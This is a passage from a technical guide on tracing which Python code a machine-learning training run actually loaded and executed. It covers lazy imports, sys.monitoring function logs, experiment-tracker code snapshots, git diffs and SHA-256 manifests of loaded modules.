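1. When Python reaches the statement, it does not look for the file. It assigns a placeholder object to the name `evaluation` and adds the name to a set called `sys.lazy_modules`. Nothing appears in `sys.modules`.
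2. Training starts, possibly for hours, and `evaluation.py` remains unread.
3. When the program first uses the name, for example by calling `evaluation.run(model)`, Python calls `__import__`. It then finds, compiles and executes the file in the ordinary way, adds the module to `sys.modules`, and replaces the placeholder.
4. If the import fails, the error appears at this point, and Python tries again the next time the program uses the name.

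In step 3, Python uses the search path and the files as they are at that moment. If someone edits `evaluation.py` three hours after launch and the first pass takes six hours, the rank will load the edited version. Unlike the mid-run changes that come with restarts and new workers, this one can happen in a rank that has run uninterrupted since launch.

Galindo Salgado and colleagues discuss a similar risk for tools that install packages. If such a tool installs something while some of its lazy imports are still pending, the new files could replace a module it has not yet loaded. They recommend that these tools load everything before installing.

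If a program never uses a lazily imported module, Python never loads it. JetBrains' *Explicit Lazy Imports Are Coming to Python 3.15* tests this with a plotting script that imports pandas, a data-analysis library, without using it. With ordinary imports, pandas accounted for half of the loading time. With `lazy` added to the import statements, pandas disappeared from the `-X importtime` output. A tool that reads import statements in the source would still list pandas, so the list of loaded modules is the better guide for a review.

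An import can be lazy without the `lazy` keyword. If a module lists names in `__lazy_modules__`, Python treats its ordinary import statements for those names as lazy. Setting the environment variable `PYTHON_LAZY_IMPORTS` to `all` does this for nearly every import at the top level of a file. With that setting, the data-loading workers in the example might never load `losses.py`, because they never compute a loss. The run's record should therefore include this variable. Imports inside functions or `try` blocks still load the module as soon as they run, as do calls to `import_module`, so the setting would not delay loading the plugin.

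Delaying an import can also change what the model learns. The plugin replaces `clip_gradients` when it runs. If `train.py` loaded the plugin with a lazy import and never used the plugin's name, the replacement would never happen. If `train.py` first used the name after one pass through the data, the model would train with the original clipping function in the first pass and the replacement in the second.

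`sys.lazy_modules` is only an approximate record of the modules still waiting to load. According to the forum thread *Sys.lazy_modules clarification*, `lazy from math import pi` adds `math.pi`, which is a number rather than a module, and an entry can stay in the set indefinitely if other code had already imported the module normally. In *Remove sys.lazy_modules?*, a developer who opened an interactive Python session found `re`, `typing` and `inspect` in the set although Python had already loaded all three. One of the feature's developers had suggested removing the set, but agreed to keep it after a maintainer of the package installer pip objected. A reviewer can use the set as a hint, but should check each name against `sys.modules`.

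A team may not be able to turn lazy imports off. PEP 810 describes a mode called `none` for that purpose, but the Python 3.15 release notes list only `all` and `normal`. According to a participant in the discussion *Remove sys.lazy_modules?*, even the standard library no longer works with lazy imports disabled.

The same thread contains a workaround, a function that goes through every loaded module, triggers any placeholders it finds, and repeats until only those that fail are left. In one participant's test with pip, the search took about 10 milliseconds, which is too slow for pip but irrelevant to a job that lasts days. Calling such a function just before training would load the waiting modules at a known time, but the list of loaded modules would then include some that the run never needed. This seems worth it for a long run, though lazy imports are very new, and late problems with them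 delayed the Python 3.15 release by a week (van Kemenade, 2026, *Python 3.15.0 candidate 3 is here!*).

### Recording function calls

Finding out whether a function ran requires monitoring the program as it executes. Python has long had two functions for this. `sys.setprofile` registers a function that Python calls whenever the program enters or leaves a function, including functions in native code. `sys.settrace` registers one that Python can also call before each line. Debuggers traditionally use `sys.settrace`, as do coverage tools, which report the lines a test suite ran.

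`sys.settrace` and `sys.setprofile` each work on one thread at a time. PyTorch calculates gradients for GPU operations on threads that it starts from native code, so a custom gradient function written in Python could run on every step without appearing in the trace. If the tracing function raises an error, Python removes it and the trace stops. Every call to `sys.settrace` or `sys.setprofile` raises an audit event, so an audit log can be used to detect that another library replaced the tracer.

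In 2014, Murta, Braganholo and colleagues, in *noWorkflow*, described a research system that combined call records with records of modules and the environment. Users typed `now run script.py` instead of `python script.py` and did not have to change their code. For each run, noWorkflow worked in two stages:

- Before starting the script, it saved the script's text and its function definitions, along with details of the machine, the operating system and the environment variables. It found modules with Python's `modulefinder` library, which follows import statements from file to file without running them. For each module it saved the name, version, path and, where available, source code.
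- While the script ran, a profiling function recorded calls with their arguments, return values and times. The system also replaced Python's `open` function with a version that saved a copy of each file before and after the script used it.

It stored the records in a small database and the files in a directory beside the script. It named each file with the hash of its contents, so it kept only one copy of identical files.

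Murta and colleagues demonstrated noWorkflow on a 39-line weather script. The script had four import statements but depended on 703 modules, and a single run made 156,086 function calls. Recording every call would have overwhelmed the user, so noWorkflow kept only calls to or from functions the user had written.

There is little evidence on how much overhead recording adds. The 2014 paper describes the overhead in preliminary experiments as "not burdensome" but gives no figures. A 2017 paper on noWorkflow, by Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, demonstrates the tool on a rainfall analysis and also reports no timings. It notes that records can grow considerably when a script contains large loops. It suggests, among other things, moving heavy computation into separate files, because by then noWorkflow recorded calls only from the main script by default.

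Unlike the simple audit hook, noWorkflow would have saved the text of `losses.py` and `sampler.py` on the example run, including the uncommitted edits. It would have missed the plugin, because no import statement names it. Murta and colleagues knew that a script's dependencies could change while it ran, but they considered this very rare and wanted to avoid the overhead of checking before every call. That choice was fair for short scientific scripts but suits a training run less well, since the run may last for days and take a module's name from a configuration file. Copying every file the program opens would also be impractical with terabytes of training data.

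### Recording each function once

Python 3.12, released in 2023, added a lower-overhead mechanism, `sys.monitoring`, which Mark Shannon had proposed in PEP 669. A tool registers a callback for a type of event, such as the start of a function or a new line. Python then modifies the bytecode in memory so that it calls the tool wherever that event occurs. The callback can return `sys.monitoring.DISABLE` to switch off that event at that location.

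This suits a reviewer who wants to know whether a function ran and doesn't care how often. Python makes one callback per function, even if the function runs a million times. The following module records each function in a process once:

```python
# funclog.py
import os, sys

def install(log):               # log is an open file descriptor
    mon = sys.monitoring
    tool = 4                    # any free number from 0 to 5
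    mon.use_tool_id(tool, "funclog")

    def started(code, offset):
        line = f"{code.co_qualname}\t{code.co_filename}\n"
        os.write(log, line.encode("utf-8", "backslashreplace"))
        return mon.DISABLE

    mon.register_callback(tool, mon.events.PY_START, started)
    mon.set_events(tool, mon.events.PY_START)
```

The bytecode changes affect every thread in the interpreter, so this log would include the custom gradient function that `sys.settrace` can miss. Running a module's body also counts as starting a function, named `<module>`, so the log lists Python modules imported after the call to `install`.

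This log is the first record to show that `clip_gradients` (F) was replaced. A rank's log has a line for the replacement function, with the path `/shared/plugins/schedule_v2.py`, and no line for the original in `stepping.py` unless the replacement calls it. The log also distinguishes imported code from executed code. A worker's log has a `<module>` line for `losses.py` but no line for the function that computes the loss.

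The table compares what a rank's records would contain on Python 3.14, assuming that `train.py` installs the function log before its other imports:

| | `-v` | `-X importtime` | `sys.modules` after start-up imports | `sys.modules` at a checkpoint | Function log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `train.py` | Nothing | Nothing | Path | Path | Functions that ran |
| B: `losses.py` | Path | Name | Path | Path | Functions that ran |
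| C: `sampler.py` | Path | Name | Path | Path | Functions that ran |
| D: `schedule_v2.py` | Path | Nothing | Nothing | Path | Functions that ran |
| E: `tokenpack` | Path of the cache | Name | Path | Path | Functions that ran |
| F: replaced `clip_gradients` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The replacement and its path |

None of these records contains the text of the code, so none can show that `losses.py` differs from the commit.

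Recording each function only once also loses information about when it ran. If the plugin restored the original `clip_gradients` halfway through training, the log would show that both versions ran, but not which steps used each one. Calling `sys.monitoring.restart_events()` after every checkpoint turns the events back on and produces a separate list for each interval. Workers that start with `fork` need the same call, because they inherit the rank's memory, including the record of which events are already off. Without it, a worker's log would omit every function that the rank had run before creating the worker.

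### Recording lines, and what it costs

Sometimes a list of functions is too coarse. Suppose the edited `losses.py` contains this:

```python
if config.ignore_short_answers:
    loss = loss * (lengths > 20)
```

The function log shows only that the surrounding function ran. A line trace can show whether the second line ran, and therefore whether the model learned anything from short answers. The trace would not show the value of `lengths` or how many examples the condition removed.

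Line tracing with `sys.settrace` can slow a program considerably. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger measured the slowdown in their 2023 paper on SlipCover, a coverage tool that removes its own instrumentation from lines the program has already executed. Their benchmarks included the test suites of scikit-learn and Flask, a Sudoku solver, and programs from Python's standard benchmark suite. Coverage.py, the most widely used tool, had a median overhead of 180%, compared with 5% for SlipCover. At those rates, a ten-hour program would take 28 hours with coverage.py and ten and a half with SlipCover. Coverage.py has since added support for `sys.monitoring`, so the 180% figure applies to its older method.

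None of these benchmarks is a GPU training run. As with audit hooks, the slowdown is probably much smaller in a rank that mostly waits for its GPU than in a worker that processes text in Python loops. The two tools should differ most in those workers, because the same few lines run for every training example.

If a run is already under way without tracing, Python 3.15's new sampling profiler, Tachyon, can partly substitute for it. Tachyon can attach to a running process and record which functions are active up to a million times a second, with virtually zero overhead according to Python's release notes. Any function in a sample was certainly running, but a sample can't establish that code did not run, because a function that takes a millisecond once an hour will probably never appear.

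### When PyTorch compiles the function

Tracing relies on the interpreter executing a function's own bytecode, but this is not quite what happens in the many training programs that speed up their models with `torch.compile`. The first time a program calls a compiled function, PyTorch analyses the function's bytecode, collects the tensor operations into a graph, and generates faster code for them. On later calls, the interpreter runs a short replacement that calls the generated code.

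Suppose `train.py` compiles the loss function, which calls a helper, `smooth_labels`. PyTorch can merge the helper's operations into the same graph. The function log might then have no line for `smooth_labels`, although its arithmetic affects every update to the weights, and a line trace might show few or none of the lines in either function. When PyTorch can't put some code in the graph, it usually runs that code as ordinary Python, so a trace may include some parts of a function and omit others. At least in a compiled function, a missing line is therefore poor evidence that code did not run.

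Setting the environment variable `TORCH_LOGS` to `graph_code` makes PyTorch print the operations it collected, with references to the source lines they came from. A team that compiles its loss function should save this output with the trace. It can also call `torch.compiler.set_stance("force_eager")` to run a few steps without compilation. The missing lines then appear in the trace of those steps, but the steps are a separate run and could take a different branch.

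Compilation also adds code that nobody on the team wrote. PyTorch's default compiler writes generated Python files to a cache directory and loads them into the rank, so a list of modules may contain paths that aren't in any repository or package. A reviewer will need the graph output to connect these files to `losses.py`.

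## Code snapshots taken by experiment trackers

Experiment trackers can save the text of the code, which logs and traces usually leave out. These programs record each training run, typically its settings, its results over time and the files it produced, so that a team can compare runs and find old ones.

Trackers are widely used. Idowu, Osman and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Experiment Management Tools*, surveyed 81 practitioners and found that 70% used a specialised tool for their experiments. The true share may be lower, because they recruited partly at industry conferences on machine learning. Of the rest, 52% did not know that such tools existed or what they were good for. In a separate six-hour experiment, 15 student developers did typical machine-learning tasks and answered factual questions about their runs. They made fewer errors and completed more of the work with a tracker than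 without one. This suggests that trackers help people find what is in the records, but the experiment did not test whether the saved code was the code that ran.

Trackers save code in one of three ways, and some combine them:

- They record the commit identifier and a diff, a line-by-line list of the edits that nobody has committed.
- They copy the source files in a directory.
- They look up which modules the program has imported and copy the files behind them.

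### A commit and a diff

To save code this way, a tracker goes through roughly these steps:

1. It looks for a git repository, usually starting from the directory where the job was launched. According to Weights & Biases' *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?*, that company's tracker finds the commit only if the current working directory is inside a git folder.
2. It runs `git rev-parse HEAD`, which prints the identifier of the commit that is checked out.
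3. It runs `git diff HEAD`, which prints the differences between that commit and the working tree, and saves the output as a patch file.

To restore the code, someone checks out the commit and runs `git apply` on the patch. The patch is small and easy to review because it contains only what the researcher changed since that commit.

Step 3 needs `HEAD` because, according to Git's documentation, plain `git diff` compares the working tree with the index, where git collects changes for the next commit. If a researcher has run `git add losses.py` but has not committed, plain `git diff` prints nothing for that file, and a tracker that relied on it would lose the edit.

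Neither command includes files that git doesn't track. When Git compares a commit with the working tree, it looks only at tracked files. In the example run's repository, the output would look like this:

```
$ git status --short
 M losses.py
?? sampler.py
$ git diff HEAD --stat
 losses.py | 4 ++--
 1 file changed, 2 insertions(+), 2 deletions(-)
```

`git status` lists `sampler.py` as untracked, and the diff omits it. Trackers built on `git diff` also miss untracked files. A participant on ClearML's support forum told a user whose edits seemed to be missing that ClearML saves uncommitted changes only from tracked files. The researcher could fix this by running `git add sampler.py` before launch, but someone who forgot to commit a file may well forget to add it too.

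Diffs have some other omissions:

- **Ignored files.** Teams list files in `.gitignore` so that git leaves them alone, often whole directories of generated code. Git doesn't track these files unless somebody forces it to, so the diff leaves them out, and so does the default output of `git status`.
- **Submodules.** A submodule is another git repository nested inside the first at a particular commit. By default, `git diff` prints only the identifiers of the submodule's commits. The option `--submodule=diff` prints the changed lines.
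- **Binary files.** Without the `--binary` option, the patch says that a binary file differs but doesn't contain the new version.
- **Commits that exist on one machine.** If the researcher never pushed the commit to a server, the identifier is useless to anyone else, and the diff can't be applied without it.

A launcher can cover most of these cases by making its own commit before each run:

```
export GIT_INDEX_FILE=/tmp/run17.index
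git read-tree HEAD
git add --all
tree=$(git write-tree)
commit=$(git commit-tree "$tree" -p HEAD -m "Run 17")
unset GIT_INDEX_FILE
git push origin "$commit:refs/runs/17"
```

These commands use a temporary index, so they don't disturb the researcher's branch or anything already staged. `git add --all` adds both the edited `losses.py` and the untracked `sampler.py`, and the last line sends the commit to the server. The commit still omits ignored files and uncommitted edits inside submodules. It also includes, and so uploads, any large dataset or password file in the repository that `.gitignore` doesn't exclude.

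### How four trackers capture git changes

Weights & Biases, MLflow, ClearML and Neptune all save a commit identifier and a diff, but they differ in the details.

Weights & Biases saves uncommitted edits in files named `diff.patch` or `diff_<sha>.patch`, which users can view in the run's file list. Its client also gets the contents of changed submodules from git if the installed version supports this.

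MLflow 3.4 added automatic git versioning. After a program calls `mlflow.genai.enable_git_model_versioning()`, MLflow records the branch, the commit, whether the repository has uncommitted changes, and the diff. The feature is experimental and designed for applications that call language models. It links each logged request to a version of the application, so it is poorly suited to training jobs.

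MLflow's guide says the diff ensures "complete reproducibility", which is too strong for a repository with an untracked `sampler.py`. According to the guide, MLflow creates or reuses a version for each combination of branch, commit and dirty state. If the dirty state is only true or false, two different edits to `losses.py` on the same commit would share a version. Databricks' *Track versions of Git-based applications with MLflow* describes a cruder alternative that names each version after the first eight characters of the commit identifier, so edited and unedited code from the same commit always get the same name.

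ClearML stores the diff with each task, its term for a run, and prints a warning about uncommitted code, according to its *FAQ*. It can also rerun the task on another machine, where a program called an agent fetches the repository at the recorded commit, applies the diff and starts the script. A gap in the record therefore affects what the second run executes.

In the support thread *Hi, I Have A Question Regarding Trains And Git*, from when ClearML was called Trains, a user edited a script and ran it remotely, but the remote machine executed the committed version without the edits. Changes to notebooks had pushed the user's diff over a limit of 500,000 bytes, so the tracker had saved a one-line warning in its place. Notebooks are a likely cause of oversized diffs because the files contain their output, including images. The FAQ's answers about uncommitted code do not mention a limit, and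 newer versions may handle large diffs differently. A team can check by making a large edit and looking at what ClearML stores.

One user reported that ClearML did not detect changes inside a repository's submodules. In another thread, a user found that version 1.0.5 captured some of these changes but two later test versions captured nothing, although running `git diff --submodule=diff` by hand produced the correct diff every time. That user was creating tasks with `Task.create`, which compares the code with the branch on the server, not with the local commit. Teams that depend on these diffs should probably test them again after upgrading the tracker.

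ClearML also lets a launcher supply the repository information. According to ClearML's *Environment Variables*, `CLEARML_VCS_DIFF` replaces the diff that ClearML would have recorded, and an empty value turns off the logging of uncommitted changes. Supplying the information this way is useful in containers, which often have no `.git` directory, but the record is then only as accurate as the values the launcher provides.

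Neptune's git capture was in some ways the most thorough of the four. According to Neptune's *Enable or disable Git tracking*, it saved a diff against `HEAD`, and if the local branch and its remote counterpart were at different commits, it saved a second diff against the remote version. With the second diff, a colleague could reconstruct the code even if the researcher had never pushed the latest commits.

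OpenAI acquired Neptune, and the hosted service closed on 6 March 2026. According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the company then permanently deleted all stored data, so users who had not exported their diffs lost them. Neptune gave users a three-month transition period and made separate arrangements with customers who ran the software on their own servers.

### A copy of a directory

A tracker can avoid git by copying source files. In Weights & Biases, a program can call `run.log_code()`, which by default saves every `.py` file under the current directory. Or it can set `code_dir` when it starts the tracker, which saves the `.py` files in a directory and its subdirectories, along with any `requirements.txt` and `Dockerfile`. Both methods would save the edited `losses.py` and the untracked `sampler.py`, because they copy files whether or not git tracks them.

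The copy depends on the starting directory. If the example's team launched the run from a subdirectory called `scripts`, a copy of the current directory would miss everything above it. The default for `log_code` also leaves out configuration files, shell scripts and the source of GPU routines written in C++ or CUDA. In the example, the configuration file contains the name of the plugin, so the team should save it too. The `include_fn` option allows this:

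```python
run.log_code(".", include_fn=lambda path: path.endswith((".py", ".yaml", ".cu")))
```

Copying a directory usually saves more code than the run used. The copy may include five old versions of the loss function, and a reviewer needs an import log to tell which one `train.py` imported.

Weights & Biases disables code saving for all teams by default. A team's administrator can turn it on for that team's runs, unless the organisation's administrator has enabled the "Disable default code saving" setting. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, part of a Harvard engineering handbook, tells researchers to request code saving in their scripts but warns that the code will not upload until an administrator allows it.

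The company's documentation is not entirely consistent about this. Weights & Biases' *How do I log metrics without saving my code?* states that the tracker logs code by default. It may be referring to the commit and the diff, since the settings it describes control those:

- Setting `WANDB_DISABLE_CODE` to `true` turns off all code tracking, including the commit identifier and the diff.
- Setting `WANDB_IGNORE_GLOBS` to `*.patch` keeps the diff on the machine that ran the job but doesn't upload it.

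Both are environment variables, so a researcher may have set them in a shell configuration file years ago. A team can most easily check what it is saving by opening a recent run and looking for the code and the patch file.

When a program calls `wandb.init()` inside a Jupyter notebook, Weights & Biases adds a hook that saves the code executed in the session, along with displayed outputs. This is closer to a record of execution than any of the file copies. People often run notebook cells out of order, or edit a cell and run it again, and the saved notebook file shows only the final text. The session history would contain both versions of an edited cell. It covers only code in the cells, so if a cell imports `losses`, the history includes the import statement but not the loss function.

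### The files behind the imported modules

Sacred, an open-source Python framework for running experiments, finds the source files to save by starting from the modules a program has loaded. Greff, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *The Sacred Infrastructure for Computational Research*, observe that researchers under deadline pressure often change something quickly and start a run without committing, so they designed Sacred to save source files without relying on version control.

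An older version of Sacred's source code shows how the search works:

1. When `train.py` creates an `Experiment` object, Sacred goes through the script's global names, which include everything the script has imported at the top level so far.
2. If a name refers to a module, Sacred looks that module up in `sys.modules`. If the name refers to a function or class, Sacred looks up the module that defined it.
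3. It checks whether the module's file is in the main script's directory or one of its subdirectories, and whether the path matches the module's name.
4. If so, Sacred treats the file as source code. It reads the file from disk and stores its name with an MD5 sum, a hash from an old but still common algorithm.
5. Otherwise, Sacred treats the module as a package and records only its name and version.

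An observer, the part of Sacred that writes records to a database or a disk, then stores the source files with the run.

Sacred's *Collected Information* says that this should work in more than 95% of use cases but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. Greff and colleagues write that the search works well for experiments with a few source files but misses files imported deeper in the program. If `losses.py` imported `loss_terms.py`, for example, `train.py` would have a global name for `losses` but none for `loss_terms`, so Sacred would not save `loss_terms.py`. Modern training code often has hundreds of files that import each other, so it may fall outside the 95%. Users can add missing files by hand with `add_source_file()` if they know which ones are missing.

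Sacred could find more files by searching all of `sys.modules` after the first training step. Other tools save every file a program uses, including data and system libraries. Greff and colleagues mention several, including ReproZip, and explain that Sacred captures less so that it is light enough to use on every run. A tool like ReproZip should catch the example's plugin, but saving large training datasets with it is as impractical as noWorkflow's file copying.

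Sacred also has an `--enforce_clean` option. According to Sacred's *Optional Features*, a run started with this option fails immediately if the repository has uncommitted changes. It would stop the example run because of the edits to `losses.py`. If the researcher committed those edits but left `sampler.py` untracked, the run would probably start, because Sacred does this check with GitPython, a library that ignores untracked files by default.

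### What each method saves from the example run

The table applies when the trackers work as intended, `train.py` creates its Sacred experiment after its import statements, and nobody edits a file during the launch.

| | Commit and diff | Copy of the repository's `.py` files | Files behind imported modules (Sacred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `train.py` | Exact text | Exact text | Exact text |
| B: `losses.py` | Exact text, after applying the diff | Exact text | Exact text |
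| C: `sampler.py` | Nothing | Exact text | Exact text |
| D: `schedule_v2.py` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| E: `tokenpack` | Nothing | Nothing | Name and version |
| F: replaced `clip_gradients` | The original function | The original function | The original function |

The diff and the directory copy do not include the plugin (D) because `/shared/plugins` is outside the repository. Sacred does not record it because `train.py` loads it inside the main function, after Sacred has finished searching. If `train.py` loaded it earlier, Sacred would list `schedule_v2` as a package with an unknown version but would not save its text, because the file is not under the main script's directory.

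A team that knows about the shared directory can save it with a second call to `log_code`. That call would also save the replacement for `clip_gradients` (F), which is in the plugin. Without the plugin's code, all three records contain a `clip_gradients` function that looks correct but that no rank used. This is arguably worse than a missing file, because a reviewer has no reason to doubt the function.

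One way to test a snapshot is to restore it on a machine without access to the shared directory and try to run one training step. The version restored from the commit and diff would stop at `import sampler`, and the other two would stop when `train.py` tried to load the plugin. The test finds missing files but can't detect a file with the wrong contents.

The version number recorded for `tokenpack` (E) is useful only if the package came from a published release. Developers often install their own packages in editable mode (`pip install -e`), so that Python imports the files directly from a working directory and edits take effect the next time a program starts. Suppose a colleague had installed `tokenpack` this way from a folder in their home directory. Its version number might stay at 0.3.1 through months of edits, and none of the three methods would save the edited files.

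The package's installation records would not help much either. In *Source files aren't listed in dist-info/RECORD for editable installs* (2022), the GitHub user fofoni found that an ordinary installation lists every source file in `RECORD`, but an editable one lists only metadata such as the readme and the licence. Recent versions of pip mark editable installations in another metadata file, `direct_url.json`, which includes the path to the working directory. A launcher can check for this mark and save a commit and diff for each editable package as well.

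### Edits between the snapshot and the import

A tracker saves files as they are on disk at one moment, and Python may have read them at another. Suppose the loss function in `losses.py` multiplies one term by 0.5:

- At 10:00:00, a rank imports `losses.py`.
- At 10:00:20, the researcher changes 0.5 to 0.7 for the next experiment and saves the file.
- At 10:00:30, the tracker runs `git diff HEAD`.

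The model trains with 0.5, but the saved diff contains 0.7. Large training programs can take a minute or more to import everything and connect their ranks, so the time in which an edit can cause this mismatch is not always short. ClearML usually inspects the repository in a background thread while the program continues, which makes the order of imports and inspection harder to predict. Setting `vcs_repo_detect_async` to `false` in its configuration makes the program wait for the inspection to finish. Sacred has a similar problem because it reads each file from disk after Python has imported it.

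The snapshot can also come before the import. If a launcher takes the snapshot when the researcher submits the job, and the job then waits in a queue for six hours, the ranks will import whatever is on disk when the job starts. The same applies to code that Python loads late, such as the modules that new workers import at the start of each pass.

When a training script restarts, it may reconnect to its existing run in the tracker. Neptune's guide warned that resuming a run overwrote the diff files, so the tracker would lose the record of the code used for most of the training. The guide suggested uploading a separate copy of the original diff, but the line that uploaded it had to be removed before resuming, or it would overwrite the copy too. With any tracker, it is safer to put the restart count in each snapshot's name so that every restart adds a new snapshot.

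The most reliable way to close the gap is to make the snapshot first and run the job from it. Cloudera's *Snapshot Code* describes a commercial platform that takes a git snapshot of the whole project when a user first launches an experiment. The snapshot leaves out anything listed in `.gitignore`, and Cloudera tells users to list files above 50 MB there. A team with its own cluster can do something similar with the commit that the launcher made earlier:

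```
git worktree add --detach /runs/17 "$commit"
cd /runs/17
```

This creates a new directory containing exactly the files in the commit. If the launcher starts the job there and makes the directory read-only, every rank, worker and restarted process reads the same version of the repository. The researcher can keep editing the original files without crashing the run. A file missing from the commit usually causes an error within the first few minutes. The launcher still has to copy the plugin and any editable packages into the directory and change `PYTHONPATH` to match, or they will remain outside the snapshot.

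If running from a copy is impractical, the launcher can take one snapshot before the imports and another after the first training step. If the snapshots match, the files probably did not change in between, although somebody could have edited a file and then reverted it. Hashing the code that Python loaded avoids this uncertainty.

### Ranks that read different files

Training scripts commonly start the tracker only in rank 0, to avoid logging 16 copies of the same loss curve. The code snapshot then describes only the files that rank 0 could access. This is probably good enough if the example's two machines share a network drive for their code. But if each has its own copy of the repository and someone forgot to update the second machine, half the ranks could use an older `losses.py`, and the tracker wouldn't show it.

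An easy safeguard is to run the earlier git commands on each machine, up to and including `git write-tree`, and compare the identifiers it prints. The identifier depends on the names and contents of all the files it covers, so machines with the same files get the same identifier. If the identifiers differ, a launcher could block the job, or at least save both versions.

*yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a research tool of the same name in which each process writes its own file at the end of a run, and an additional file links them. The files use PROV-JSON, a format based on an international standard for describing where data came from, so other programs can read them without a particular company's tracker. The researchers used the tool in benchmarks on more than 500 GPUs at once, but they do not report how much it slowed the jobs down.

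How much code yProv4ML records depends heavily on how the user sets it up. It automatically saves environment variables and a list of required libraries, but unlike Sacred, it does not search for source files. A program saves a file by passing its path to `log_artifact`, which also accepts a training step and a time. The option to collect data from all processes is off by default. If every rank in the example called `log_artifact` for `losses.py` at the start and at each checkpoint, a reviewer could see whether the file differed between the two machines or was edited halfway through training. To save the plugin, `train.py` would need a separate call that passes the path in the loaded module's `__file__` attribute.

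## Hashing the code that was loaded

A recorder can avoid mismatches caused by edits made between the import and a tracker's snapshot by hashing code as Python loads it. The usual choice is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. For practical purposes, two files with the same SHA-256 hash have the same contents. The hash doesn't contain the code, so a team still needs a snapshot or a repository to find the matching code.

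### Choosing what to hash

The same module can exist as a source file, a bytecode cache and a set of code objects in memory, and native libraries have no Python form at all. A matching hash proves something different for each:

| What to hash | What a match proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source file on disk | The file contained exactly this text when the recorder read it | Whether Python loaded this text |
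| Bytecode cache | The cache contained exactly these bytes | Whether they came from the source file of the same name |
| Code object in memory | The process held this compiled code at that moment | Whether the code ran, and with what settings |
| Native library | The file is a copy of a known build | Which source code went into the build |

A hash mismatch is harder to interpret. Adding a comment to `losses.py` changes the file's hash without changing the loss it computes. Compiling the same source twice can also produce native libraries with different hashes, because many C compilers put random values in their output, according to pip's *Secure installs*.

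Two machines can also compile the same text into bytecode caches (`.pyc` files) with different hashes, because each file's 16-byte header includes the source file's modification time by default. Skipping the header when hashing removes this difference, although *PEP 552* (Peterson, 2017) notes that other details of the format can also vary.

### One number per rank

Source files are the easiest place to start. This module makes a manifest, a list of the modules a process has loaded with the path and hash of each:

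```python
# manifest.py
import hashlib, sys

def file_hash(path):
    try:
        with open(path, "rb") as f:
            return hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
    except OSError:
        return "unreadable"

def manifest():
    entries = []
    for name, module in sys.modules.copy().items():
        path = getattr(module, "__file__", None)
        if isinstance(path, str):
            entries.append((name, file_hash(path), path))
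    return sorted(entries)

def summary(entries):
    lines = "".join(f"{name}\t{digest}\n" for name, digest, _ in entries)
    return hashlib.sha256(lines.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The `manifest` function sorts its entries because two ranks can import the same modules in different orders. The `summary` function then hashes the names and file hashes into a single value. It leaves out the paths, so machines that keep identical code in different directories get the same result.

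PyTorch uses a similar algorithm to decide whether it can reuse code it compiled earlier. In version 2.6, it feeds the name and contents of each of its own modules, in sorted order, into one SHA-256 hash. The hash covers the PyTorch modules on disk, whether or not a rank has imported them.

A toy hash with three digits shows how one changed file affects the summary. Start at 0. For each file hash in the list, multiply the running total by 7, add the file hash, and keep the last three digits. The table does this for four modules from the example run, using invented file hashes:

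| Module | File hash on 15 ranks | Running total | File hash on rank 11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `losses` | 412 | 412 | 530 | 530 |
| `sampler` | 087 | 971 | 087 | 797 |
| `stepping` | 655 | 452 | 655 | 234 |
| `tokenpack` | 230 | **394** | 230 | **868** |

Fifteen ranks get a total of 394, and rank 11 gets 868. Comparing rank 11's manifest with one of the others shows that only the `losses` line differs. With three digits, about one changed list in a thousand would produce the same total by chance, but with SHA-256 that chance is negligible.

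If a manifest has 2,000 lines of 150 bytes, the manifests of 10,000 ranks take up 3 GB and their summaries 640 KB. The launcher can collect the summaries and keep one full manifest for each distinct summary.

Some differences are harmless. For example, rank 0 often imports a tracker that the other ranks don't use, which changes its summary. Before raising an alarm, a launcher should check whether any module has two different hashes or one list is just longer. It should also compare workers only with other workers, because the workers in the example run never load the plugin.

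`sys.modules` includes the native modules that Python imported, but not the libraries that those modules load. In PyTorch, those libraries contain most of the code that does the arithmetic. On Linux, a process can find them in `/proc/self/maps`, which lists every file mapped into its memory and adds "(deleted)" to a path if someone has since removed or replaced the file. A complete manifest should include these libraries and the Python executable.

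### When the source file is not what ran

In the toy example, rank 11 may have trained with the same loss function as every other rank. Suppose all 16 ranks imported `losses.py` and 15 of them made their manifests. Somebody then saved an edit to the file, and rank 11 made its manifest a second later. That manifest would contain the hash of a version that rank 11 had never loaded. If the edit had come after the imports but before the first manifest, all 16 summaries would match but describe the wrong version.

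Bytecode caches can cause the same error even if no one edits the code during the run. By default, Python checks a cache only against the source file's modification time and size, and the cache's header stores the time in whole seconds. If a script changes 0.5 to 0.7 in `losses.py` in the same second as the previous save, the size and stored time still match, and Python may load a cache that contains 0.5. The manifest would contain the hash of the file with 0.7.

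The developer Devin Bayer complained about this in the Python bug report *SourceLoader uses stale bytecode in case of equal mtime seconds*. A maintainer closed the report in 2017 and recommended the hash-based caches that Peterson had just proposed. Bayer objected that these would not become the default, so most users would still have the problem.

People rarely save a file twice in one second, but some build systems give every source file the same fixed timestamp so that repeated builds produce identical results. Only the file's size then distinguishes one version from the next. Anyone who can write to the cache directory can also put different code in a `.pyc` file and copy the expected time and size into its header.

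A few standard modules, including `os`, are another exception. Since version 3.11, Python has normally loaded them from copies built into the interpreter, yet `os.__file__` still points to a source file that Python did not read.

### Hash-based bytecode caches

Peterson's proposal, which Python adopted in version 3.7, allows a cache to contain a 64-bit hash of the source file in place of the time and size. There are two modes:

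- With a **checked** cache, Python reads and hashes the source file at each import. If the result differs from the hash in the header, Python compiles the source again and writes a new cache.
- With an **unchecked** cache, Python loads the compiled code without checking the source. This mode is for systems where something else, such as a Linux package manager, keeps the two in step.

Checked caches solve the problem with `losses.py`, because changing 0.5 to 0.7 changes the hash. Unchecked caches make the problem worse because, as the proposal *“__pysource__” file layout for installed modules* points out, Python silently ignores any later edit to the source. If someone debugging `tokenpack` added a line to its installed source, a manifest of source files would show the change even though no rank had used it.

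This command creates checked caches for every module in a directory:

```
python -m compileall --invalidation-mode checked-hash /env/tokenpack
```

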